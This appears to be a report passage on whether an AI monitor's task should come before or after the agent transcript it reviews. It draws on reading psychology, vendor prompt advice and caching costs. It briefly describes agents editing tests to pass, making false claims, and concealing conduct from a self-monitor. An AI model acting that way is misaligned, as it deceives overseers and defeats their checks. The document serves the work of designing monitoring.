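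Each student read two passages, one of them without preparation. Before reading the other, some students typed answers to ten questions, some answered them silently, and some read ten statements of what they would learn. For example, where the question asked which planet has no internal magnetic field, the students given statements read that the passage would name that planet. Five minutes after reading, the students took a multiple-choice test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

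| Before reading | Material in the questions or statements | Related material | Passage read without preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed answers | 62 | 53 | 49 |
| Silent answers | 57 | 48 | 43 |
| Statements only | 57 | 48 | 46 |

The statements raised scores by 11 points on the material they named, compared with 13 and 14 for the questions. That difference was too small to show that answering questions works better. None of the three activities lowered scores on related material. The students who typed answers were later asked what they had done with each question. They most often said they had just read it and thought of nothing, or thought that they didn't know. If they remembered correctly, wrong guesses can't account for much of their gain.

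These results favour attention over guessing as the explanation, but Rivers and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which questions worked better than statements of what to learn, by 0.26 to 0.84 standard deviations. In their own experiment, students had to look at each statement for at least five seconds and most often reported trying to memorise it, so they may have paid more attention to the statements than readers usually do. Rivers and colleagues also cite an older meta-analysis by Klauer, in which stated learning objectives improved learning of the material they covered by 0.40 standard deviations. So being told what to look for probably helps people even if they don't guess, though perhaps less than trying to answer a question does.

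### From a reader's memory to a monitor's verdict

Even the experiment with statements measured what students remembered once the passage was gone. The delay was five minutes in that experiment, a day in Kliegl and Bäuml's and a week in Latimier and colleagues'. A monitor still has the transcript in its prompt when it gives its verdict, so it has little to gain from an early question if the main benefit for people is that they don't forget the answer. If the question mainly improves how people take in the text, the benefit more closely resembles the way an early task statement steers a model. St. Hilaire and colleagues take the second view, but a memory test can't cleanly separate the two effects.

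Hamaker's review doesn't remove this limit. It found that adjunct questions had similar effects whether or not readers could consult the text while answering them, but the benefit still showed up on a later test. The review doesn't show whether knowing the question in advance helps readers judge a text they have in front of them.

Most prequestion studies count only correct answers, so they don't measure anything like a monitor's false-alarm rate. Kliegl and Bäuml also counted wrong answers in the final test, and found no significant difference between people who had seen the questions in advance and people who had not. But every question in that test had an answer in the text. People in these experiments were never asked to look for something that might not be there, so the results can't show whether an early question makes a reader more likely to find a fault in a record that has none.

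## Studies of people who read or search with a purpose

A monitor's instructions often begin with a role, such as "you review the work of coding agents", which gives the monitor a goal but no particular fact to find. Psychologists have studied such goals separately from prequestions. In some experiments, people received a new goal after reading, which is the closest human equivalent of a task-last prompt.

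### Reading as a burglar or a home buyer

For *Taking Different Perspectives on a Story*, Pichert and Anderson (1976) wrote a story about two boys who skip school and go to one boy's house. Some details would interest a burglar, such as a coin collection and a side door that is always open. Others would interest a home buyer, such as a damp basement and a leaking roof. They divided the story into 72 ideas, and students rated how important each idea was to a burglar, to a home buyer, or to a reader with no assigned role. The burglar and home-buyer rankings correlated at only 0.15, so an idea's importance depended mostly on the reader's goal.

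Another 113 students read this story or a similar one about an island, some with a role and some without. After 12 minutes of other work, they wrote down everything they could remember. On average, they recalled 48 percent of the ideas that were most important from their point of view and 25 percent of the least important ones. A week later, they recalled 68 percent of the important ideas they had written down the first time and 53 percent of the unimportant ones.

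The burglar role worked better than the home buyer role. The correlation between a detail's importance to a burglar and its recall by the "burglars" was 0.57, but the equivalent correlation for the "home buyers" was only 0.16. The home buyers had kept their role in mind less, and Pichert and Anderson suggest that few students know or care much about buying a house. A prompt sentence that gives a monitor a role has a similar weakness, because it depends on the model's own idea of what someone in that role looks for.

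### A new role after reading

In a later experiment, reported in *Recall of Previously Unrecallable Information Following a Shift in Perspective*, Anderson and Pichert (1977) gave 39 students the same story and had them recall it twice. Half switched roles before the second attempt. The table shows the percentage they recalled of 15 details that matter mainly to a burglar and 13 that matter mainly to a home buyer.

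| Role while reading, then role at second recall | Burglar details: first, second recall | Home-buyer details: first, second recall |
|---|---|---|
| Burglar, burglar | 68, 69 | 39, 35 |
| Home buyer, home buyer | 70, 68 | 58, 58 |
| Home buyer, burglar | 54, 64 | 58, 56 |
| Burglar, home buyer | 73, 61 | 37, 42 |

Students who switched roles recalled 7.1 percentage points more of the details that had just become important, while students who kept their role recalled 2.9 points less of the details that were still unimportant to them. Nobody knew about the new role while reading, so the students who switched must have already stored details that were irrelevant to their original goal, and the new goal helped them find those details in memory.

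The effect was small, since 7 percent of about 14 details is about one detail per person. Chance produced a larger difference between the two home-buyer groups, which recalled 70 and 54 percent of the burglar details on the first recall despite identical treatment up to then. Some of the lower-scoring group's later improvement may therefore be an unusually low score returning to normal. However, a second experiment also found a gain. All 16 students in it switched roles, and they recalled 10 percentage points more of the newly important details.

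Another possible explanation is that students remembered these details the first time but left them out as irrelevant. When asked, nine of the 12 who gave a clear answer insisted that they had written down everything they could remember. Seven students described using the new role to search their memory. One recalled a colour television only when thinking about what a burglar could steal.

After switching roles in the second experiment, students also recalled 21 points less of the details that the new role made unimportant, and a few said they had left them out on purpose. A monitor that gets a second question about the same transcript might likewise stop reporting what it found for the first.

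### Combining an early and a late goal

Anderson, Pichert and Shirey (1979), in *Effects of the Reader's Schema at Different Points in Time*, separated the effect of a goal during reading from its effect during recall. They gave 215 high-school students a role before reading the story about the house, and half switched roles before their only attempt to recall it. The table shows the percentage of details recalled.

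| | Important to the role at recall | Unimportant to the role at recall |
|---|---|---|
| Important to the role while reading | 51 | 43 |
| Unimportant to the role while reading | 41 | 32 |

Having a relevant goal while reading raised students' recall by 10 or 11 points, and having one during recall raised it by 8 or 9. The effects were independent, so students did best when the same goal applied both times. These two effects closely parallel the distinction between steering and read-out, and they support stating a monitor's task both before and after the transcript.

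The table is less useful for judging whether task-first or task-last is better. The 41 percent comes from students who had read for a different purpose, whereas a monitor with a task-last prompt need not have a competing purpose. The 43 percent comes from students who had a different goal when they recalled the story, which is worse than having a relevant goal stated only at the start.

A new goal given after reading helped recall less after a long delay. In another experiment by Anderson and colleagues, students who switched roles soon after their first recall attempt remembered 35 percent of the newly important details they had missed the first time, compared with 6 percent for students who kept their role. When the second attempt came two weeks later, the figures were 11 and 5 percent, and the difference was no longer significant. Baillet and Keenan (1986), in *The role of encoding and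 retrieval processes in the recall of text*, also found that a new perspective changed what people recalled immediately but not a week later. A monitor's stored hidden states don't fade over time, so the immediate results are more relevant.

### When an explanation comes too late

Experiments by John Bransford and Marcia Johnson in the early 1970s seem to contradict these results. One of their passages describes washing clothes without mentioning clothes or water, using vague instructions such as arranging things into groups. According to InThinking, a teaching website, 52 people heard the passage and were told its topic beforehand, afterwards or not at all. Knowing the topic improved their recall only if they were told it beforehand.

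In a similar experiment, the missing information was a picture that made sense of an obscure passage. Knowt's *Bransford and Johnson (1972)*, a set of study notes, gives the average number of ideas recalled out of 14:

| Condition | Ideas recalled |
|---|---|
| No picture, passage heard once | 3.6 |
| No picture, passage heard twice | 3.8 |
| Picture before the passage | 8.0 |
| Picture after the passage | 3.6 |
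| Picture before the passage, with the objects rearranged | 4.0 |

The rearranged picture contained all the right objects but helped little, so listeners needed to know how the objects were related. Hearing the passage again without the picture helped no more.

Anderson and colleagues reconcile the two sets of results by pointing out that the story about the house makes sense to anyone. A reader looking for valuables can still understand that a roof leaks, and so can store that fact. Listeners who didn't know that a passage was about laundry could make little sense of its sentences, so they had stored little that a late explanation could help them recall.

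This suggests separating the monitor's question from the background needed to understand the transcript. The invented transcript about the discount bug is like the story about the house, because anyone who knows programming can follow it without being told what to look for. A transcript full of internal code names, in which an agent "moves amber to the north ledger", is more like the laundry passage. If "amber" means customer data and "the north ledger" is a public server, the monitor probably needs that information before it reads the entry. It could still be asked afterwards whether the agent leaked data.

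### Relevance and reading time

Readers may remember relevant material better simply because they spend longer on it. Kaakinen, Hyona and Keenan (2002), in *Perspective effects on online text processing*, tracked the eye movements of people reading about four countries to decide whether a particular one would be a good place to live. People looked longer at information about that country and remembered it better. Kaakinen and Hyona (2005), in *Perspective effects on expository text comprehension*, found the same with 36 readers of a text about four rare illnesses.

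Other experiments found better memory without extra reading time. In *The effect of relevance instructions on reading time and learning* (2005), McCrudden, Schraw and Kambe told people before they read which information would be relevant. People learned the relevant parts better but did not spend longer reading them. When the same parts were irrelevant, people learned them less well and read them more slowly. In *Effects of Task Relevance Instructions and Topic Beliefs on Reading Processes*, 88 people read arguments on both sides of an issue. They spent equal time on relevant and irrelevant text but remembered the relevant text better, whether or not they agreed with it.

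Average reading times may hide different strategies. In *Exploring how relevance instructions affect personal reading*, 52 students spent longer on relevant text on average, but some spent extra time on the irrelevant text and others hurried through it. Interviews linked these differences to the goals the students had set themselves and the strategies they used.

The experiments without extra reading time are more encouraging for task-first monitors. A goal can evidently change what a reader takes from a sentence in the same amount of time, and an early task statement could do this in a model. People may also benefit from a goal by spending more time on relevant text, but a transformer has no equivalent of this during prefill.

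McCrudden and Schraw, in *Relevance and goal-focusing in text processing*, distinguish instructions that target particular segments of a text from instructions that give the reader a perspective or a purpose. In a monitor's task statement, "check every edit to a test file" targets segments, "read this as a security auditor would" gives a perspective, and "decide whether a person should review this run" gives a purpose. Evidence that one kind of instruction helps human readers may not apply to the others.

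### What people miss while they look for something else

Concentrating on a task can also make people miss an unexpected object in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, people watch a video of two teams passing basketballs and count the passes made by the team in white. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that about half of them don't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

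Even experts miss such things in their own field. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe in which 24 experienced radiologists searched five CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan also contained an image of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

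People are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are looking for. In experiments described by Hults and colleagues, people who tracked black shapes and ignored white ones noticed an unexpected dark grey object more often than a light grey one. The pattern reversed when people tracked the white shapes. The gorilla in the scan may have been harder to notice because it was dark and lung nodules are bright. If monitors behave similarly, a monitor looking for altered tests may report a deleted test but not the false claim in entry 7.

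Doctors also miss real medical problems, not just a gorilla in a lung scan. In one study that Hults and colleagues cite, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists who had to rule out a malignant melanoma missed signs of iron poisoning from a metal object. In another, CT scans taken for other reasons showed that patients had an extra rib, but only about a quarter of the original reports mentioned it. Some of these radiologists may have seen the rib and thought it not worth mentioning, so the reports don't show how many failed to notice it.

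Hults and colleagues warn that many medical studies attribute errors to inattentional blindness without good evidence. They argue that a proper test needs an object that is entirely unexpected, a task that people can complete without noticing the object, and a direct measure of whether they noticed it. Only the first unexpected object counts, because people who have seen one will look for others. This strict definition matters less to an operator who only wants to know how many faults a reviewer misses.

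According to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, radiologists learn to look for incidental findings, which are problems outside the main question, and may have search strategies specifically for them. But many incidental findings turn out not to need any action, and reporting them can lead to unnecessary worry and treatment. Allowing a monitor to report "anything else" involves the same trade-off between missed faults and false alarms.

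### Clinical history and forensic context

Being told what to look for also has clear benefits. Hults and colleagues describe a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 of the patients. Two radiologists who had been told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. But every patient had a lesion, so the study can't show whether the instruction also made the radiologists see lesions in healthy patients. They may have found more partly because they were more willing to report a lesion, just as a monitor can catch more problems by flagging more transcripts.

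Doctors who order a scan usually include some of the patient's history. The history may help the radiologist decide where to look, but it may also suggest a diagnosis. Information about a suspect can similarly affect a forensic examiner, so some forensic scientists propose that examiners record what a fingerprint or other trace shows before they learn anything about the suspect that might influence them.

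This proposal withholds only information that points towards a particular verdict, so it doesn't imply that a monitor should receive its task late. A forensic examiner still knows from the start that the job is to examine a fingerprint. For a monitor, "did the agent change a test to make it pass?" is a task, while "another monitor has already flagged this run" is a hint about the answer. Background such as the user's discount rule is neither, and the monitor can't judge the edit without it.

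An operator who wants to follow the forensic procedure should get a verdict from a prompt without the hint and save it before revealing anything more. Putting the hint after the transcript would not protect the verdict, because the monitor could still use the hint when it answers. Tapwal and colleagues' experiments on small judges show why withholding the hint may be worthwhile, since just labelling the source of two summaries completely changed how one judge chose between them.

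### Which human findings carry over to language models

Unlike a transformer during prefill, a person can skip a paragraph, slow down at a difficult sentence, turn back a page, or forget what was on it. Findings that depend on where people look or what they forget therefore have no direct equivalent in a transformer, but findings about what readers take from a text before they know its purpose may have one.

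The finding that some students remembered the leaking roof only after switching roles has the clearest parallel in models. Oldfield and colleagues' trained monitors got most of the information they needed from hidden states that a model had computed before the question appeared.

An early goal can also change how a model encodes a text, as it does in people. In Sen Sharma and colleagues' experiments, a model given the question first marked matching items in a list as it read them. But the benefit is less reliable in models than in people. Abhinandan and colleagues found that an early question changed how models encoded an image, but repeating the question early in a prompt that already ended with it helped some models and hurt others. Memory may be one reason for the difference. Someone who reads a story for two minutes can retain only part of it, so it matters which part they retain. A model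 encodes only some information about each token, but it doesn't have to discard one token's entry to keep another's.

Bransford and Johnson's result probably applies only partly to monitoring models. If an explanation comes after an obscure transcript, the transcript's hidden states can't reflect it. But the people in those experiments heard the passage and had no text to reread, while a monitor can quote the obscure lines in its reasoning and interpret them again. A late explanation should therefore most impair a monitor that gives its verdict immediately. A researcher could test this by replacing the file and command names in a set of transcripts with invented words, then putting a glossary either before or after each transcript.

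People also look back at earlier text when they learn that it matters, and a model can do something similar if the transcript is repeated or if it reasons in writing. Radiologists sometimes stop looking once they have found one abnormality, and a monitor that reasons may likewise stop listing evidence once it has enough to answer "yes".

The models in Shin's radiology test behaved much like people showing inattentional blindness, although the models may have detected the dangerous finding and left it out. With an open model, a researcher could check this by training a classifier to detect the unmentioned finding from the hidden states. If the classifier succeeds, the model probably encoded the finding but didn't report it.

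Hults and colleagues suggest an additional review by people with different expectations or goals, because the unexpected finding might be part of their task. This may help whatever the cause. For a transcript, adding a reading in which the model isn't told what to look for, alongside the one with the specific question, would serve the same purpose.

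## What developers recommend, what published prompts do, and what each order costs

Anyone who builds a monitor has to choose whether to put the instructions before or after the transcript, though experiments have not yet settled which order is more accurate. The companies that make the models publish advice on this, and under their pricing, the cheaper order depends on the workload.

### Advice from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

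Anthropic and Google both recommend putting the question last. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, advises developers with more than about 20,000 tokens of input to put long documents near the top, above the query, instructions and examples. Anthropic says this improves performance on all its models but gives no figure. On an earlier page, it put the gain in response quality at up to 30 percent, especially for complex inputs with several documents. It doesn't describe the tests behind that figure, so developers can't tell what the typical gain was or whether any of the tests resembled monitoring.

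According to Google's *Long context*, Gemini models perform better "in most cases" with the query at the end, especially when the prompt is long. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* describes two failures that such advice is meant to prevent. The model may drop restrictions and formatting requirements that appear too early in a complex prompt, and it may stop at the first match when relevant information is scattered through a long input. A monitor that stops early might report the edited test in entry 5 of the invented transcript but miss the false claim in entry 7.

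Google's advice is less consistent about restrictions than about questions. The Gemini 3 guide puts prohibitions at the end of the prompt, but Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* puts "behavioral constraints" and the model's role at the top. A rule such as "do not flag corrections to a mistaken test" could count as either a prohibition or a behavioral constraint. The advice may be out of date for Google's newest models, since Google released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, 2026.

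OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, which covers an older model, recommends putting instructions both before and after a long context, because this did better in OpenAI's tests than either position alone. When the instructions appear only once, OpenAI found that putting them above the context works better than putting them below it. This advice therefore contradicts Anthropic's and Google's only for prompts that state the task once.

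Part of the disagreement may arise because GPT-4.1 doesn't reason before it answers unless prompted to, and in most experiments reasoning made order matter less. Anthropic and Google recommend putting specific instructions, as well as questions, after the documents, so a difference between instructions and questions can't explain the disagreement. The experiments also don't suggest that each company's models simply do best with the order it recommends. *LongReason* found that GPT-4o did better with the question last, and McCammon found that Gemini models located quotations better with the quotation first.

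OpenAI's newer guides don't repeat the GPT-4.1 advice. *Using GPT-5.5* recommends putting the fixed parts of a prompt first and the changing parts last, to reduce cost. *Using GPT-6.2* gives no advice on which order is more accurate, but it does announce a change to how instructions are placed. Developers can send instructions in a field separate from the input, and starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's software adds the contents of that field after the input. A monitor with its policy in this field and the transcript in the input could therefore switch from task-first to task-last when the developer changes only the model's name. If the detection rate then changed, the developer would probably attribute the difference to the new model.

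None of the three companies has published its tests of order in full. Google's *Prompt design strategies* suggests trying different orders and comparing the responses, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 guide tells developers to build their own tests.

### The order in published prompts

Several well-known prompts for monitors and safety classifiers state the task first and end with a short request for the verdict. The template for Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety classifiers, gives the task and a list of unsafe categories, then the conversation, then a request for an assessment in a fixed format. The prompt in *Classifier context rot* has much the same structure. With gpt-oss-safeguard, developers normally put the policy in the system message and the content in the user message, so nothing follows the content. Meridian Labs' template instead puts its question after the transcript.

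The companies' own sample prompts also vary in order. OpenAI's sample for GPT-4.1 has a reasoning strategy and the user's question, then the documents, then a cue to think step by step and list the relevant documents. It doesn't repeat the question, although the same guide recommends putting instructions both before and after the documents. Anthropic's sample for medical records starts with the model's role, which is to help doctors diagnose illnesses, and puts the detailed request after the records.

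| Prompt | Before the content | After the content |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Task, categories of harm | Request for a verdict, answer format |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Policy | Nothing |
| *Classifier context rot* | Question, categories of harm | Guidance on weighing evidence, answer format |
| Meridian Labs | Role, notice of what follows | Question, request for an explanation, answer format |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sample | Reasoning strategy, question | Cue to reason, answer format |
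| Anthropic's medical sample | Role, general task | Detailed request |

A short reminder at the end of a prompt differs from a full restatement of the task. For the invented transcript, a reminder would be "Give your verdict on the transcript above, yes or no." A restatement would ask again whether the agent changed a test to make it pass instead of fixing the code. Only the restatement puts the criterion after the transcript, where the model's hidden states for the criterion can reflect what the agent did. A template in Google's *Prompt design strategies* for its cloud platform ends with an intermediate option, a "recap" that repeats the key points, especially the constraints and the output format.

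In Abhinandan and colleagues' image experiment, a short cue recovered far less accuracy than a full restatement did. A reminder may still keep the monitor from answering a user's request that appears at the end of the transcript.

The popularity of task-first prompts is weak evidence that they are accurate, because developers have other reasons to use them. Chat software encourages developers to put policies in the system message, which usually comes first. Task-first prompts are also cheaper when one policy is applied to many inputs, as is usual for a classifier. Developers also copy templates that already work. Meta trained Llama Guard on task-first prompts, so it would probably do worse with its categories moved to the end, even if a general-purpose model did better.

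### How caching reuses part of a prompt

Prompt caching stores the keys and values that a model computes for the beginning of a prompt, so the model doesn't have to compute them again if another prompt starts with the same tokens. If one token changes, OpenAI can reuse the stored results only up to that token.

In a task-last prompt, the causal mask prevents the question from affecting the transcript's hidden states, so an operator can cache them and reuse them for every question. A task-first prompt lets the question affect how the model encodes the transcript, but the model must then process the transcript again for each new question.

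Storing a token in the cache for the default period costs 1.25 times the normal input price on OpenAI's newer models and, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, on Claude models. Reading a stored token costs a tenth of the normal price on most models, a twentieth on GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. At the one-tenth rate, caching saves money from the second request, because processing the shared beginning of two requests costs 1.35 times the price of processing it once, instead of 2 times. For ten requests, it costs 2.15 times that price instead of 10, according to OpenAI.

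Caching also saves time, which matters if a monitor has to approve an action before an agent takes it. Around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic reported that caching a 100,000-token book cut the wait for the first word of a response from 11.5 to 2.4 seconds.

### Many questions or many transcripts

Suppose an operator wants to put 20 questions of 300 tokens each to a monitor about one transcript of 50,000 tokens, with a separate request for each question. If the questions come last, the model processes the transcript once:

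50,000 + 20 × 300 = 56,000 tokens

If the questions come first, it has to process the transcript again for each one:

20 × (300 + 50,000) = 1,006,000 tokens

Putting the task first therefore requires prefilling about 18 times as many tokens. The difference in computation is somewhat smaller, because each question's tokens still have to attend to the whole cached transcript.

The result reverses when one long policy applies to many short transcripts. With a 10,000-token policy and 1,000 transcripts of 2,000 tokens, the totals are

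task-first: 10,000 + 1,000 × 2,000 = 2,010,000 tokens

task-last: 1,000 × (2,000 + 10,000) = 12,000,000 tokens

so task-last needs six times as much. The advice to put fixed material first thus implies task-last in the first case and task-first in the second.

More generally, if an operator applies N tasks of q tokens each to M transcripts of r tokens each, then

task-last = M × r + M × N × q

task-first = N × q + M × N × r

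With many tasks and many transcripts, the second term dominates in both lines, so it is cheaper to put the longer text first. For monitors of coding agents, the transcript is nearly always the longer text.

Many operators, however, run each transcript through a monitor only once, with one short question, and they can choose the order based on accuracy alone. Caching a 300-token question across 1,000 transcripts of 50,000 tokens each would save 0.6 percent of the tokens. In practice it would save nothing, because the question is too short to cache. Anthropic's minimum is 512 tokens on its newest models, and OpenAI's is 1,024.

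Bills differ less than these token counts do, because cached tokens still cost money. The table shows the input cost on Claude Opus 5.5, at $4 per million tokens.

| Workload | Task-first | Task-last |
|---|---|---|
| 20 questions, one transcript | $4.02 | $0.46 |
| One policy, 1,000 transcripts | $10.05 | $48.00 |

The monitor's reasoning adds the same cost in both orders, so it narrows the relative gap further. Output on this model costs $20 per million tokens. If the monitor writes 1,000 tokens for each verdict, the costs in the first row become $4.42 and $0.86, and those in the second become $30.05 and $68.00.

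An operator can also lose the saving by sending all 20 questions at once. Anthropic makes a cached transcript available only once the response to the first request has started, so the operator would pay to store the transcript 20 times. The total would be $5.02, which is more than the cost without caching. The operator can avoid this by sending one question and waiting for its response to begin before sending the other 19. OpenAI also lets developers fill the cache in advance without generating a response.

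Stored results also expire. Anthropic keeps them for five minutes by default, counted from the start of the latest request that used them. If an operator sends the questions one at a time and the monitor takes six minutes to answer the first, the stored transcript will expire before the second. Anthropic also offers an hour of storage at twice the normal input price. Text that varies can also prevent reuse, so a developer who puts a run number or the time above a fixed policy pays full price for the policy in every request.

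### The cost of stating the task twice

Stating a single short question both before and after the transcript adds very little processing. With a 300-token question and a 50,000-token transcript, the model processes 50,600 tokens instead of 50,300. The second copy can add much more when the operator wants to reuse the transcript or the policy. The table shows how many tokens the model has to process in the two workloads, including a version with a 50-token reminder after the transcript.

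| Arrangement | 20 questions, one transcript | One policy, 1,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Task-first | 1,006,000 | 2,010,000 |
| Task-last | 56,000 | 12,000,000 |
| Task on both sides | 1,012,000 | 12,010,000 |
| Task-first with a reminder | 1,007,000 | 2,060,000 |

With a long policy, repeating the full text after every transcript eliminates the saving, while a reminder adds only 2.5 percent. Developers who apply long policies therefore have a strong financial reason to end with a reminder, even if repeating the full policy would be more accurate. They could instead repeat a 300-token summary of the most important definitions, for a total of 2,310,000 tokens. This would put some of the criteria near the verdict, but developers would have to guess which ones will matter.

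With many questions about one transcript, the early copy is the expensive one, because it makes the transcript's states specific to a single question. The operator can avoid this by listing all 20 questions before the transcript and then repeating only one of them after it in each request. The beginning of the prompt stays the same, so the total is

6,000 + 50,000 + 20 × 300 = 62,000 tokens

or about 11 percent more than task-last. The model would then encode the transcript after reading every question, but with its attention spread over 20 of them. The experiments on steering don't show how much of the benefit would survive, since they used one question at a time.

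A general notice, such as "You will answer questions about whether a coding agent behaved honestly", can go before the transcript without affecting reuse if it is the same in every request. Anthropic's medical sample and Meridian Labs' template both open with a notice of this kind.

### Checking an agent while it works

Some monitors check an agent after every step, so the transcript grows between verdicts. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps of 500 tokens each and the monitor has one 300-token question. Without caching, the model would process about 2.6 million tokens over the whole run. With caching, it processes only the new step and whatever comes after it each time.

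| Task statement | Task-first | Task-last | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300-token question | 50,300 | 80,000 | 80,300 |
| 10,000-token policy | 60,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,060,000 |

The operator also pays to read the cache at each step. For the short question, this adds a cost in either order about equal to processing another 125,000 tokens at the one-twentieth rate, so the choice of order changes the bill only modestly. For a long policy, a task-first prompt with a reminder is by far the cheapest way to keep part of the task near the verdict.

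To get these savings with the question last, the developer has to mark the end of the transcript as the place to stop storing results. If the mark comes after the question, the next request won't match what was stored, because the transcript's new step is where the question used to be.

The cheapest arrangement is to put the monitoring question to the agent's own model in the same conversation, as Oldfield and colleagues did with open models. The transcript is then already in the cache. At the one-twentieth rate, asking about a 50,000-token transcript costs as much as processing 2,800 new tokens, compared with 50,300 for a separate monitor that reads the transcript from scratch. This is necessarily a task-last design. The question must also go to the same model, with the same tools and system message, before the cache expires. A more serious drawback is that the model has to report on its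 own conduct, and a model that has concealed something from the user may also conceal it from the monitor's operator.

### Answering many questions in parallel

An operator could also put all 20 questions after the transcript in one prompt and ask for all the verdicts in one reply. This takes the same 56,000 tokens of prefill and avoids paying for 19 cache reads. But the other questions and any earlier verdicts can then influence each verdict. Xu and colleagues found that a criterion's position in such a list changed its score.

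Asking for many things at once can also lower accuracy. Google reports that Gemini can find a single fact in a long context about 99 percent of the time, but does less well when it has to find several. Google says that retrieving 100 facts with that accuracy would probably take 100 requests, and it recommends caching to reduce the cost.

Operators who run an open model can keep the questions apart by changing the attention mask. A token in a question may then draw on the transcript and on earlier tokens of its own question, but not on any other question. If the transcript has five tokens and two questions of two tokens each follow it, the tokens may draw on the following:

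| Token | Position assigned | May draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Question A, first token | 6 | Transcript, itself |
| Question A, second token | 7 | Transcript, both tokens of A |
| Question B, first token | 6 | Transcript, itself |
| Question B, second token | 7 | Transcript, both tokens of B |

Both questions start at position 6, as if each came directly after the transcript. Apart from rounding errors, each question then has the same hidden states as it would in its own prompt. The model needs only one stored copy of the transcript, and it can write all the answers at the same time if the mask also keeps them separate. Commercial services generally don't let customers change the mask, so customers have to send separate requests with a cached transcript, which gives the same separation at a higher price.

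Parallel answering has the same weakness as any task-last prompt, and this should matter most for unusual criteria such as a company's 5 percent rule. An operator could ask 18 familiar questions in parallel and give each of the two unusual ones its own task-first reading. The shared reading would use 55,400 tokens and the two separate readings 100,600 together. The total of 156,000 compares with about a million if every question had its own task-first reading.
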